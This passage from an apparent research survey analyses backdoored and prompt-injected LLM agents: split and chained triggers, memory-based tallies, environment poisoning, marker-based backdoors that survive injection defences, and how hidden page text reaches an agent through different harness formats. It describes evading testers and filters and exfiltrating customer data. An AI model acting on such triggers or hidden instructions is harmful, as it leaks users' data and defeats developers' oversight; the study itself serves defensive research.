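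The 4% comes from runs in which AgentLM's input contained only the last part, so the shortcut was not completely removed. With any two of the three parts, no model's false-trigger rate was above 1%. A measured rate of zero over 393 runs is still consistent with a true rate of just under 1%.

Llama returned to safe behavior in 78% of runs when the last part of the trigger was missing and in 57% when the middle part was missing. The other three models did so in at least 95% of runs in every case. In its remaining runs, Llama neither carried out the payload nor returned to safe behavior. This is a minor failure for the attacker, though an agent that strays from its task in the middle of a purchase could attract attention.

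Results were less clear-cut for other versions of the chain. In one, the request contained a different rare string and the agent had to buy something in a certain price range. AgentLM carried out the payload in 20% of runs that contained only the first two parts. In another, which used an ordinary adverb in the request and a particular brand as the target, it hardly ever misfired. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the rare string gives slightly sharper boundaries than the adverb, but these results suggest the opposite.

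Their results for a model that sees the shop as images are also inconsistent. The summary gives a success rate of 100% at the third step, while the detailed breakdown gives 75%. Every number in the summary matches AgentLM's results, so the numbers may have been copied by mistake, and 75% is probably correct.

#### A shop owner can't start this chain

The chain starts in the user's request, so a shop owner can add or remove the later strings but can't make the agent take the first malicious action. When Qiu and colleagues kept both page strings but left out the request string, the payload appeared in at most 1% of runs. Chain-of-Trigger is therefore good evidence that an agent can follow a multi-step condition, but not that someone who controls a website can hijack the agents that visit it. The attacker would also have to put a rare string into the request or persuade the user to type it.

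#### Why some backdoored agents became better shoppers

Qiu and colleagues compared three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned on clean shopping data and one trained with the backdoor. Each cell below gives the share of ordinary shopping tasks that these versions completed, in that order:

| Model | Normal shop | First reply blank | Some replies random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38 / 56 / 68% | 0 / 59 / 61% | 26 / 39 / 47% |
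| AgentEvol-7B | 80 / 78 / 80% | 0 / 55 / 78% | 58 / 55 / 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / 6 / 3% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 4 / 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 / 18 / 10% | 1 / 22 / 10% | 1 / 8 / 7% |

AgentLM and AgentEvol had already been trained on WebShop, and their backdoored versions did better than their clean fine-tuned versions in every column. The step-back examples are the likely reason. They train the model to go back when a page doesn't fit what came before, as happens when a chain is broken. Going back also makes sense when the shop returns a blank page or the agent has clicked on the wrong product. Clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they give little practice in recovering.

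Llama and Qwen3 are general models that could hardly shop before fine-tuning, so they needed to learn the basics, which clean demonstrations teach most directly. Their backdoored versions probably spent part of their training on malicious and step-back examples before they had mastered an ordinary purchase. The backdoored versions outperformed the original models in most cases, but never the cleanly fine-tuned ones.

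AgentLM's gain in the normal shop is unlikely to be due to chance. Out of 200 tasks, the backdoored version completed 28 that the clean fine-tuned version failed, and failed 4 that the clean version completed. In the same shop, the backdoored AgentEvol scored only two points higher than its clean fine-tuned version and the same as the original model.

The evidence for robustness to noise is mixed. AgentEvol's jump from 55% to 78% after a blank first reply is large, but when the third reply was blank instead, backdoored AgentLM completed only 3% of tasks, compared with 7% for both other versions. The results for random replies are even less convincing, because most of those shopping runs contained no random reply, and nearly all of the apparent gain came from them. In the runs that did contain one, the backdoored agents completed 1.8% of tasks (AgentLM, about one run) and 8.8% (AgentEvol,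 about five runs).

Qiu and colleagues didn't train an agent on harmless step-back examples without the malicious ones, so the backdoor itself may have contributed nothing to the higher test scores. Even so, a developer choosing between the two fine-tuned versions of AgentLM by those scores would pick the one with the backdoor.

### The arithmetic of splitting

Splitting a trigger makes accidental activation rarer and testing harder, but it also reduces the number of agents the attacker can reach. In the illustrative example below, each string turns up by chance in one run in 1,000, an agent visits each source that contains part of the trigger with a probability of 0.2, and all these events are independent. The tester has a list of 1,000 candidate strings.

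| Parts | All appear by chance | The agent visits every source | Combinations for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 run in 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 run in a million | 4% | 499,500 |
| 3 | 1 run in a billion | 0.8% | about 166 million |

The second column is 0.001ⁿ and the third is 0.2ⁿ. The last column is the number of ways to choose n strings from 1,000. For n = 3, this is 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000.

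#### Accidents

An agent that handles 50,000 runs a month would encounter a single such string about 50 times a month, but all three together only once in roughly 1,700 years. Accidental activations are far more likely to come from the model acting on an incomplete trigger. At least one of the three strings appears in about 0.3% of runs. If the model wrongly carried out the payload in 4% of those, the highest rate for partial chains in the main Chain-of-Trigger test, there would be about six accidental activations a month. The attacker therefore gets the full benefit of splitting the trigger only if the model almost always ignores incomplete triggers.

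Assuming independence can also underestimate how often the strings appear together, because words about the same subject tend to occur together, as do pages of the same shop. If the first string appears in one run in 1,000, the second in half of those runs, and the third in half of the runs that contain the first two, all three appear together in one run in 4,000.

#### Reach

The same dependence can also help the attacker. If most visitors to one page also open the other two, nearly 20% of agents see all three parts, rather than 0.8%. Requiring a fixed order lowers the number again, because only one in six agents that read the three pages in random order would read them in the required order.

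In a chain, chance matters mainly for the first part. If 20% of agents meet it and each of the next two steps works 95% of the time, 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 18% reach the end. This explains the appeal of a chain to an attacker, despite the additional suspicious actions. (In Qiu and colleagues' version, the 20% would have to be the share of users whose requests contain the rare string.)

#### Testing

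Trying every triple at one run per second would take more than five years. Matsuoka makes the general point that exhaustive testing from the outside becomes particularly difficult when a trigger can combine web content, available tools, permissions and earlier turns of a conversation.

But trying each combination separately is the slowest method. If the order doesn't matter, a single long run that contains all 1,000 strings also contains every pair and every triple. If the trigger has three parts in a fixed order, a random arrangement of the strings puts the parts in the right order one time in six, so 26 random arrangements have a 99% chance of including that order.

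This test might not work on a real model. A thousand odd strings in a row look nothing like the pages it trained on, and an agent that has learned to step back when a part is out of place may do so here. A chain is even harder to test this way, because the environment has to return the right page after each malicious action. The test will also miss a trigger if one of its parts isn't on the tester's list.

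### Triggers made up entirely of tool outputs

There seems to be no published test of a trained trigger whose parts all come from tool outputs. The closest is *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which spreads an attack over several sessions. Each session begins with an empty conversation, but the harness adds the agent's persistent memory to the prompt at the start.

In one experiment by Dai and colleagues, the agent reads files about a company and looks for three conditions: negative earnings, negative cash flow and halted supplies. It finds one in each session and records it in memory as a three-digit code, where 110 means it has seen the first two. When the code reaches 111, the agent sends a report to an address the attacker chose. They tested all six orders of the conditions on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the attack succeeded in 97% to 100%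 of runs.

The three conditions come from files, but the agent starts counting only after the user's first request supplies a random five-character string. Without that string, it attempted to send the report in at most 2% of runs. Dai and colleagues note that a tool's output could supply the string instead, so the whole trigger would consist of observations, but they tested the string only in the user's request.

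The tally also makes the model's task easier. When the last condition appears in a file, the model only has to combine it with a short note in its memory, rather than connect three strings scattered over a long context. Dai and colleagues trained the model on each update of the tally separately, and no training example contained the whole attack. With three conditions, there are a manageable 12 possible updates that add a new condition, but with five there are 80.

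Two thirds of the training examples carried a piece of the backdoor, which again suits an attacker who publishes the model. Every test session presented a condition that the agent hadn't seen before, so it is unclear whether the agent would ignore a repeated condition, which some of Tong and colleagues' chat models failed to do.

In Dai and colleagues' main experiment, the conditions were the tools available in each session, and the agent had to collect a piece of information in one session and send it in another. The models completed the whole five-session sequence in 72% to 95% of runs on average. This was harder than the tally, partly because the agent had to wait through sessions that lacked the tool it needed.

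Other recent work on observation triggers still relies on a single string. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten of a model's neurons, without fine-tuning the whole model. One string anywhere in the agent's context can activate the backdoor.

Models have learned to combine parts across chat turns, to follow strings from page to page once a request has started the chain, and to collect conditions from files. A trigger whose parts all appear in tool outputs would probably work too, but its reliability is unknown, especially when long pages separate the parts and the agent keeps no notes.

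## How these triggers differ from prompt injection

The triggers described so far depend on a model that someone has trained to react to them. Indirect prompt injection can take over an agent whose model nobody has altered, if the model follows instructions in the text of a web page. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating it in 2023, using instructions hidden in retrieved content. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, distinguish it from direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the chatbot.

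An injection and an observation trigger look the same to someone watching the agent. In both cases, the user makes a harmless request, the agent reads a page, and then it does something the user never asked for. Telling them apart requires examining both the text on the page and the model that read it.

### One page in two versions

Suppose the shop's page for the sneakers contains an element that visitors can't see. In one version of the page, the element contains instructions for shopping agents to send the customer's address to a certain server before they pay. In the other version, it contains a dull remark about screen readers. An ordinary agent may follow the instructions, but the remark doesn't contain any. An agent trained on runs in which the remark came just before a leak will send the address after reading it.

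| | Page with directions (injection) | Page with the remark (trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text state what the agent should do? | Yes | No |
| Must someone have altered the model? | No | Yes |
| Do other models react to the same text? | Often | Only if they have the same backdoor |
| What could a filter recognise? | Directions to an agent, and the leak they describe | At most a string that seems out of place |

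Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, describe a successful injection with a formula. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

f(q ⊕ x ⊕ z ⊕ e) ≈ f(e)

Here f is the model, q the user's instruction, x the page's own text and e the injected instructions, and ⊕ joins one text to the next. The separator z makes the model more likely to turn to e, for example by pretending that the user's task is already finished. The output is roughly what the model would have produced from e alone, so anyone who reads e can work out the payload. (An agent may also complete the user's task, which this formula leaves out.)

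For an observation trigger t, the corresponding conditions are

f†(q ⊕ x ⊕ t) = payload

f(q ⊕ x ⊕ t) ≈ f(q ⊕ x)

where f† is the backdoored model and f a clean one. Nobody can work out the payload from t, because the link between them exists only in the weights of f†.

Experiments with clean models support this distinction. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote malicious prompts meant to work on any model and planted them in documents that an agent would retrieve. The attack succeeded against 15 of 18 models, none of which they had trained to respond to it. Hu and colleagues' triggers, by contrast, never caused a model pretrained without poisoned data to produce the payload.

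Trying a suspicious page on several models is therefore informative but not conclusive, and someone also has to read the text. Three of the 18 models resisted the injection, so a page that affects only one model could still contain an injection that model is unusually susceptible to.

An injection gives a filter more to detect than a trigger does. In web data from Boisvert and colleagues, one guardrail model flagged 69% of the samples with an injection and 3% of those with a harmless-looking trigger, though three other guardrails caught few of either. Rewording also affects the two differently. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* points out that an injection can spread to other agents through a summary of the page. An injection works through its meaning, which a summary can preserve, but a summary would often drop a trigger that a model has learned as an exact string.

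In return, a backdoor attacker gives up flexibility. An attacker can rewrite a prompt injection at any time, but training fixes a backdoor's payload unless that payload is a download whose contents can change, as in Hu and colleagues' attack.

### Environment poisoning

In environment poisoning, the route that requires no contact with the developer, Boisvert and colleagues use an injection to create the backdoor. The injected text misleads the teacher agent, and the student then trains on the teacher's runs. In their notation, the altered page or tool result is

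o† = (o, t, j)

where o is the ordinary content, t the trigger and j the injected instructions, which the attacker chooses so that the teacher will probably take the malicious action. The web experiment went as follows:

1. Hundreds of explorer agents with different personalities, all running on Llama-3.1-70B, browsed websites without a set task.
2. Some pages contained a hidden element with injected instructions. When an explorer followed them, its recording showed the injected text and then the malicious action.
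3. Every four steps, up to a limit of 40, another agent read a summary of the run so far and wrote down a goal that the run could have been pursuing.
4. A ranking agent judged whether each run made sense for its goal, and only runs with high scores stayed in the dataset.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller student, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 54,000 samples that had passed. Of these, 1,242 were poisoned (2.3%).
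6. They gave the student 165 test tasks and put the same injected text in its context.

The labelling agent chooses the goal after the run, to suit what the explorer did, so a leak that doesn't disturb the browsing won't necessarily make the run look less sensible. Getting such a leak past both the labelling and the ranking may therefore be easier than Boisvert and colleagues suggest when they call it rather tricky. The 2.3% counts only samples that passed, so it doesn't measure how many pages an attacker would have to alter.

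In the tool-use experiment, the attacker controls a single tool that looks like a compliance log. Its reply contains instructions to send the customer's details to a remote server. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 4,000 samples, 200 of which (5%) were poisoned this way.

#### "Isn't this simply prompt injection?"

Boisvert and colleagues raise this question themselves, because in these experiments the injected text is also the trigger. Their answer is to compare how often the student followed the injection before and after fine-tuning:

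| Setting | Followed the injection before | Followed it after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| Web | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

They conclude that environment poisoning can make models more vulnerable to prompt injection. They also stress that the student keeps the tendency to follow the injected text, even though that text may be on a page only while the teacher is collecting runs. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) similarly describes the attack as an injection that training distils into the student.

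The increase is large and would be useful to an attacker. It shows that training made the student more susceptible to an instruction to leak data, but not that a harmless-looking string can trigger a backdoor planted this way, because the test text is still such an instruction. Other models react to that text too. The teacher must have followed it to produce the poisoned runs, and the student already followed it fairly often before training.

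The conclusion about prompt injection in general also goes somewhat beyond what was tested. The student saw the same injected text in training and in testing, so it may have learned to follow only that text. Testing it on the same payload in different wording would show whether it had learned more than a fixed string, and changing the payload as well would show whether it had become more obedient in general.

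The comparison is also weak because the baseline student had received no fine-tuning. Training greatly improved the student's ordinary work, and an agent that has learned to produce valid actions may also be better at carrying out injected ones. Clean training could equally make it stick more closely to the user's task. Without a student trained only on clean runs, it is uncertain how much of the increase comes from the poison, although better tool use alone is unlikely to explain a jump from 17% to 100%.

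#### Would a harmless trigger work alone?

In the formula for o†, t and j are separate, so an attacker could in principle place a harmless string next to the injection during data collection and later use only the harmless string. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test this. The toy model from the section on training can be extended to show why it might disappoint the attacker. It now has one weight for each text:

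log(p / (1 − p)) = b + wₜ·xₜ + wⱼ·xⱼ

As before, p is the probability of the payload, and each x is 1 if the text is on the page and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the payload has a probability of 0.1% on a clean page, and the injection raises this to 17% before any training. The harmless string has no effect yet, so wₜ = 0. Every poisoned page contains both texts, so gradient descent raises wₜ and wⱼ by the same amount. If clean runs hold b in place, the result is:

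| Text on the page | Payload before training | Payload after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless string only | 0.1% | 6% |
| Injection only | 17% | 93% |
| Both | 17% | 99.9% |

The harmless string receives half of what the student learns, which isn't enough to overcome the low starting point. The table is a reason to run the experiment, but a real model could divide the effect very differently.

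Cleaning the data carelessly could make matters worse. If a developer deletes the injected instructions from the recorded pages but keeps the actions that followed, the student is trained on examples in which a leak follows a page whose only unusual feature is the harmless string. Such examples teach an observation trigger. Removing the whole run, or at least the malicious action, avoids this.

### Models trained to obey injections

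Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, trained models to follow any instruction that appears inside a certain marker. They poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Each poisoned example contains an ordinary request, a second instruction inside the marker, and an answer that responds only to the second instruction. The request and the instruction are both harmless, so a search of the training data for dangerous content would find nothing. The attacker chooses the harmful instruction later and writes it inside the marker on a page that the model will read.

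This attack survives defences that stop ordinary injections. Developers can train a model to give the user's instruction priority over any instruction it finds in a document. One such method, StruQ, uses examples in which the document contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign adds the answer to the injected instruction as an example of what to avoid. Chen and colleagues poisoned the models first, applied the defences afterwards, and counted how often the model responded to the injected instruction in 500 phishing tests:

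| Model | Defence | Best of five ordinary injections | Marked instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | StruQ | 25.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 71.2% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 7.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 39.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 0.0% | 98.2% |

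The likely explanation, as with clean reinforcement learning, is that the defences train on injections without the marker, so they don't discourage the model from following marked ones. A developer who tested the SecAlign models with ordinary injections would see almost perfect resistance and have no reason to suspect a backdoor. However, the tests measured text answers from fairly small models, not tool calls by an agent in the middle of a task.

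Shao and colleagues poison alignment, the stage of training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, without using a marker. In one common form of alignment, the model receives two answers to each prompt and learns to prefer one of them. In each poisoned example, they join two unrelated prompts with a separator from a known injection attack and label the answer to the injected prompt as the better one.

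Adding 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones raised the success rate of one strong injection against Llama-3-8b-Instruct by 33 percentage points on average. The evaluation paired each of seven user tasks with each of seven injected tasks. The model also became more vulnerable to kinds of injection that the poisoned examples didn't use. Unlike Boisvert and colleagues, Shao and colleagues define the attack's effectiveness by comparing the poisoned model with the same model aligned on clean data.

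They argue that this isn't a standard backdoor because it has no fixed trigger. The model reacts to a general pattern, new instructions after a separator, which an attacker can write in countless ways. This seems right, and it means that a developer who tests the model with a range of ordinary injections has a good chance of noticing the weakness. The same tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor that responds only to a secret marker.

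The attacks differ in how much the page has to contain and in how freely the attacker can choose the payload after training:

| Attack | What the page must contain | When the attacker settles the payload | What a clean model does with the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation trigger | A string that asks for nothing | Before training | Continues the user's task |
| Environment poisoning, as tested | The injection that misled the teacher | Before training | Sometimes follows the injection |
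| Marked instructions | The marker and any instruction | At any time | Sometimes follows the instruction |
| Poisoned alignment | Any injection | At any time | Sometimes follows the injection |
| Ordinary injection | Any injection | At any time | Sometimes follows the injection |

Only an observation trigger lets the attacker keep the instruction off the page. In the other trained attacks, poisoning makes the model more likely to follow an instruction on the page that it might have followed anyway.

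### Attacks called backdoors although the model is unchanged

Some papers use the word *backdoor* for attacks on models that nobody has altered. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng and colleagues altered only the software and text around GPT models. They report that triggers persisted in the agents 43.58% of the time when the attack was on planning, 77.97% when it was on memory and 60.28% when it was on tools. These percentages therefore don't measure the success of trained backdoors, as the fine-tuning experiments described earlier do.

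In Feng and colleagues' formal description, an attacked agent has a tampered planning, memory or tool component, while its other components are unchanged. In the memory attacks, for example, the poisoned text repeatedly returns to the context and reinforces the attacker's instructions. Feng and colleagues tested *BadAgent*, which Wang and colleagues planted by fine-tuning, only on open models and not on GPT. It succeeded in 7% to 27% of runs, compared with at least 85% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Feng and colleagues describe no fine-tuning for these tests, which could explain the low rates.

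Outsiders can add training to some closed models. Shao and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through a service that Microsoft offers to customers. So knowing that the GPT models are closed isn't enough by itself to tell whether an attack on them used a backdoor or prompt injection. A reader has to check what the researchers did to the model in each experiment.

The three percentages match the average attack success rates for two GPT models on question answering, coding and driving tasks, which is a simpler measure than persistence. The planning figure comes from a single attack, *BadChain*. The averages leave out the web task, where attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in only 0% to 9% of runs. Including those results would lower the percentages to about 37%, 68% and 52%. The percentages are evidence that tampered plans, memories and tool results can mislead an agent, but they don't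 measure how well a trained trigger works.

Lupinacci and colleagues go further, writing that backdoor attacks on agents are also called indirect prompt injection. To show the range of these attacks, they cite the distinction between query, observation and thought attacks, which Yang and colleagues developed for trained models. The "RAG backdoor" that Lupinacci and colleagues describe is the planted document that worked on 15 of 18 models. It targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and adds them to the model's context. They note that the attacker needs no access to the training data or the weights.

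There is a reasonable case for using "backdoor" this broadly. A planted document can lie unnoticed in an agent's knowledge base until a certain question retrieves it, so the agent as a whole, including its memory, has a hidden, conditional behaviour even though its model is clean. But using one word for both attacks obscures the fact that they need different defences. Deleting the planted document removes the attack, whereas deleting a page that contains a trigger leaves a trained backdoor in the model, and it will fire again when the trigger appears elsewhere.

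Other terms are also used inconsistently. Hu and colleagues say they simulate prompt injection by adding their rare string to a request inside a block of context, although the string contains no instruction. They use the term to describe how the string arrives. *Trojan Horse* (2026) uses *environment poisoning* for malicious documents and web pages that mislead an agent while it is working for a user, whereas Boisvert and colleagues use it for tampering that corrupts training data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* classes both corrupted memories and corrupted training as poisoning, but it does separate attacks during use from attacks during training.

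A practical way to keep the terms apart is to replace the model with a clean copy, leave the pages, memory and harness as they are, and run the task again:

| Term | What the attacker changed | Result with a clean copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The model, through training or a direct edit of its weights | The payload stops |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content the agent reads, by adding instructions | The payload can still occur |
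| Memory poisoning | Entries that the agent stores and later retrieves | The payload can still occur if the entries contain instructions |
| Environment poisoning | Pages or tools that an agent visits while collecting training data | Depends on whether the page used in the test still contains the injection |

This fits Syros and colleagues' definition of a backdoor as the product of poisoned training. It also allows for combinations, since a poisoned memory entry can contain the trigger for a trained backdoor. In that case, either replacing the model or deleting the entry stops the payload.

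This test doesn't give a clear yes or no for the hybrids, because the payload becomes less frequent but doesn't disappear. A more useful measure is the success rate on the altered model minus the rate on the same model with clean training. That difference is roughly 70 points in Yang and colleagues' shopping experiment, as calculated earlier. For environment poisoning, it is 83 points in tool use and 51 on the web, but these figures use the untrained student as the baseline and could change once someone runs the clean control.

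## Why control of a website can be enough to fire the backdoor

An attacker who can write on a web page may be able to fire a backdoor without any access to the victim's computer, account or conversation. The model already contains the backdoor, the user makes an ordinary request, and the agent only has to read the trigger along the way. The argument has five premises:

| Premise | What the attacker does | What depends on luck or scale |
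|---|---|---|
| 1. Some deployed agents run a model with the backdoor | Publishes a model or poisons training data | Whether anyone deploys the model |
| 2. Such an agent opens content the attacker can write to | Places the trigger on a site, or in a listing, review, advert or public repository | Whether a backdoored agent comes by |
| 3. The trigger survives the conversion of the page into the model's input | Chooses the wording and the position | Which harness the agent uses |
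| 4. The model reacts in the middle of an unrelated task | Trains the backdoor on varied tasks | What the user has asked for |
| 5. The harness executes the action with enough permission to do harm | Chooses a payload that common tools can carry out | What the user or employer allows |

None of the five requires access to the victim, but the attacker can't guarantee any of them either.

### A backdoored agent and a page with the trigger

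Many people run models uploaded by strangers. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. A GGUF file packs a model and its settings into a single download. A model's makers usually publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers compress these into the files that people run on their own machines. Users often don't know who uploaded a file or what that person changed, and many take a high download count as a sign of safety.

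A backdoored model could therefore reach users easily. The first premise is the most uncertain of the five because the number of agents running such a model is unknown.

The second premise is much easier to support. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Bots Take the Bait* that an attacker can host a malicious site or get text onto an honest one through an advert or a compromised widget. Placing text is even easier on GitHub, where programmers share code. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) describe attacks there in two directions. A project's maintainers can attack visitors' agents through the README file, and anyone with an account can attack the maintainers' agents by posting an issue, which is a bug report or request.

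Outsiders already use their control of web content to give instructions to AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI and confirmed 12,075. Site operators had written 80.6% of these. Another 17.6% were in third-party material, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in user contributions such as comments. These were prompt injections, not backdoor triggers, but anyone who can post an instruction on a page can also post a trigger there.

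### From the page to the model's input

A backdoor fires if the trigger t is in the observation o, but the attacker controls only the page. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the observation as O(w), where w is the state of the web page and O is the harness's conversion of that state into model input. The attacker therefore needs t ∈ O(w), and putting the trigger somewhere in w may not achieve that.

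Harnesses pass web pages to agents in several forms. Some send the raw HTML, the page's source code, which contains everything but is very long. *WebShop*-style text extraction drops the code and keeps the words. Other harnesses use the accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few in the tree. Many agents receive a screenshot, sometimes with one of the text formats.

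In a small test for *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them invisible to visitors. Saxton found that text extractors take the words from the HTML without applying the styling that hides them, so they extract white text on a white background like any other text. Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page content. A visitor saw a subscription price of £52, while the model also received a request to say that the subscription was free.

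The result would be different with another format. In the table below, the column for extracted text gives Saxton's results, and the others follow from how the formats normally work:

| Where the text is | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Block that the styling switches off | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No |
| White text on white | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
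| Description of an image (alt text) | Yes | No | Yes | Usually no |
| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Visible note | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who doesn't know the harness could repeat the trigger in several places, or leave it visible if it reads like normal text. On GitHub, even HTML comments in an issue reach most agents, because the agents receive the raw text while the maintainer sees the formatted version.

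Some harnesses also clean up the accessibility tree. The one in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) deletes a piece of text if the element above it already contains the same words, so one copy of a trigger would survive. But the harness also removes certain codes for special characters, which could destroy a trigger made of unusual symbols. A trigger that spans several elements could also fail, because the tree puts numbers and labels between its parts.

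#### Long pages and summaries

A trigger can also be lost because the page is too long. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 pages with injected instructions and had 13 models summarise each page in four formats:

| Format | Followed the injected instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
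| Raw response, including technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The failures occurred because the longer formats didn't fit into some models' context windows. Raw HTML preserves a trigger best but is also the most likely to exceed a small model's context window. If a harness cuts off the end of a long page, a trigger near the top is the most likely to reach the model.

According to Khodayari and colleagues, models follow instructions in plain text more often because the conversion removes the markup that showed the text was hidden. A trained trigger might not depend on this, since the model doesn't have to accept it as a legitimate instruction. But a model that learned the trigger in one format may not recognise it in another. Testing the same backdoor in all four formats would show whether the format matters.

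Some harnesses have one model summarise the page and pass only the summary to the model that acts. A summary often drops a trigger that is an exact passage, but it would probably keep one that is a brand name, because a good summary of a product listing includes the brand. If the backdoor is in the summarising model, that model reads the trigger but may have no tools to carry out the payload.

### In the middle of another task

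The evidence that a backdoor will fire during an unrelated task is mixed. Some of the backdoors in *Kerkoporta* and in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments worked well on certain tasks and rarely or never on others. A website owner can't control which tasks visitors' agents are doing, so an attack success rate measured on familiar tasks overstates how often the backdoor would fire on the site.

Experiments on unaltered models show that a page alone can redirect an agent. In Guo and colleagues' attack, the attacker doesn't know the user's task, the model or the harness, but copies a real page and adds a pop-up that makes logging in seem necessary. The agent then enters the user's details on a fake login page. This worked in 86% of runs on average across models. Wu and colleagues tested five agent frameworks running GPT-4o against the kinds of pressure and persuasion that human fraudsters use.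 The average success rate of these attacks was 67.5%.

Neither attack involves a backdoor, and both assume the agent visits the hostile page. They do support the premises about conversion and permission, because the text reached the model and the harness carried out the harmful action.

Agents' permissions vary widely. Nakibly and Babo note that agents on GitHub often hold a token that lets them change the repository, or have a command line and access to secrets. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that documentation on more than 100 websites refers to potentially dangerous code that many agents install automatically, even without a backdoor.

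An agent that can only write text can't send anyone's address to a stranger, whatever the model outputs. Matsuoka points out that such an agent can still pass the trigger on. If it copies the trigger into an email or a shared document, another agent with wider permissions may read it there.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose agents make 10,000 visits to a page with the trigger, 1% of them by agents with the backdoor. The trigger survives the conversion in 90% of those visits. The model then reacts in 80% of cases, and the harness permits the action in half of the cases where the model attempts it:

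10,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36

The number of visits that could still end in success falls from 10,000 to 100, then 90, 72 and finally 36. Each percentage has to refer to the visits that are still left at that stage. All of these numbers are invented, and the 1% is the hardest to defend. If only that factor changes, the results are:

| Visits by backdoored agents | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
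|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 0.001% | 0.036 | 3.5% |

The last column assumes that the visits are independent, which they may not be. If all the backdoored agents are copies of the same product, they share a harness, which may allow the payload for all of them or for none. With a 50% chance of each, the average is still 36, but the attacker gets either 72 successes or none. There may also be fewer victims than successes, because one agent may visit the page many times.

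### Objections to the argument

**The attacker can't choose the victim.** This makes a web page poorly suited to attacking a particular person, but a thief who wants card details may not care whose they are. The attacker can still narrow the audience by choosing the page. For example, a trigger in a GitHub issue targets the agents that work on that project. Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden attacks in issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up in the project's workflow files.

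**The attacker doesn't need to know which agents carry the backdoor.** A clean agent that reads a harmless-looking trigger just continues with its task. If the payload sends data to the attacker's server, the attacker can see there when the attack has worked. A backdoored agent still has to visit the page, but the text can stay in place for a long time. Among Khodayari and colleagues' pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

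A new site may not rank in search results and could easily go unread. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites whose operators had manipulated search rankings to attract agents. The sites contained hidden text meant to manipulate the agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An attacker can avoid the ranking problem by posting on a site that agents already visit. Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the most popular domains overall, but shopping and job-listing sites among those domains had elevated rates.

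**The harness may allow only approved sites.** This is the most serious objection. An allowlist keeps the agent away from the attacker's own website and, if it also covers outgoing traffic, from the attacker's server. But it doesn't restrict who can write on the approved sites. An agent that handles GitHub issues, for example, has to read issues from strangers.

A payload can also work without an outside server. Nakibly and Babo describe one such attack, which an allowlist of websites wouldn't have stopped. It used hidden text in an issue for Google's Gemini CLI to instruct an agent to copy an access token into the workflow's settings, where a later step might publish it.

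### When the page's owner isn't the poisoner

The person who controls the page may have had nothing to do with training the model. In the simplest case, the poisoner posts a review containing the trigger on someone else's shopping site.

People may also exploit a backdoor that somebody else planted. Matsuoka notes that people could discover a trigger and reuse it long after the original release. What they gain depends on the payload. If the payload always sends data to the poisoner's server, a website owner who copies the trigger can harm visitors but receives none of it. But Chen and colleagues' backdoor makes the model obey any instruction inside a secret marker, so anyone who learns the marker can choose the action.

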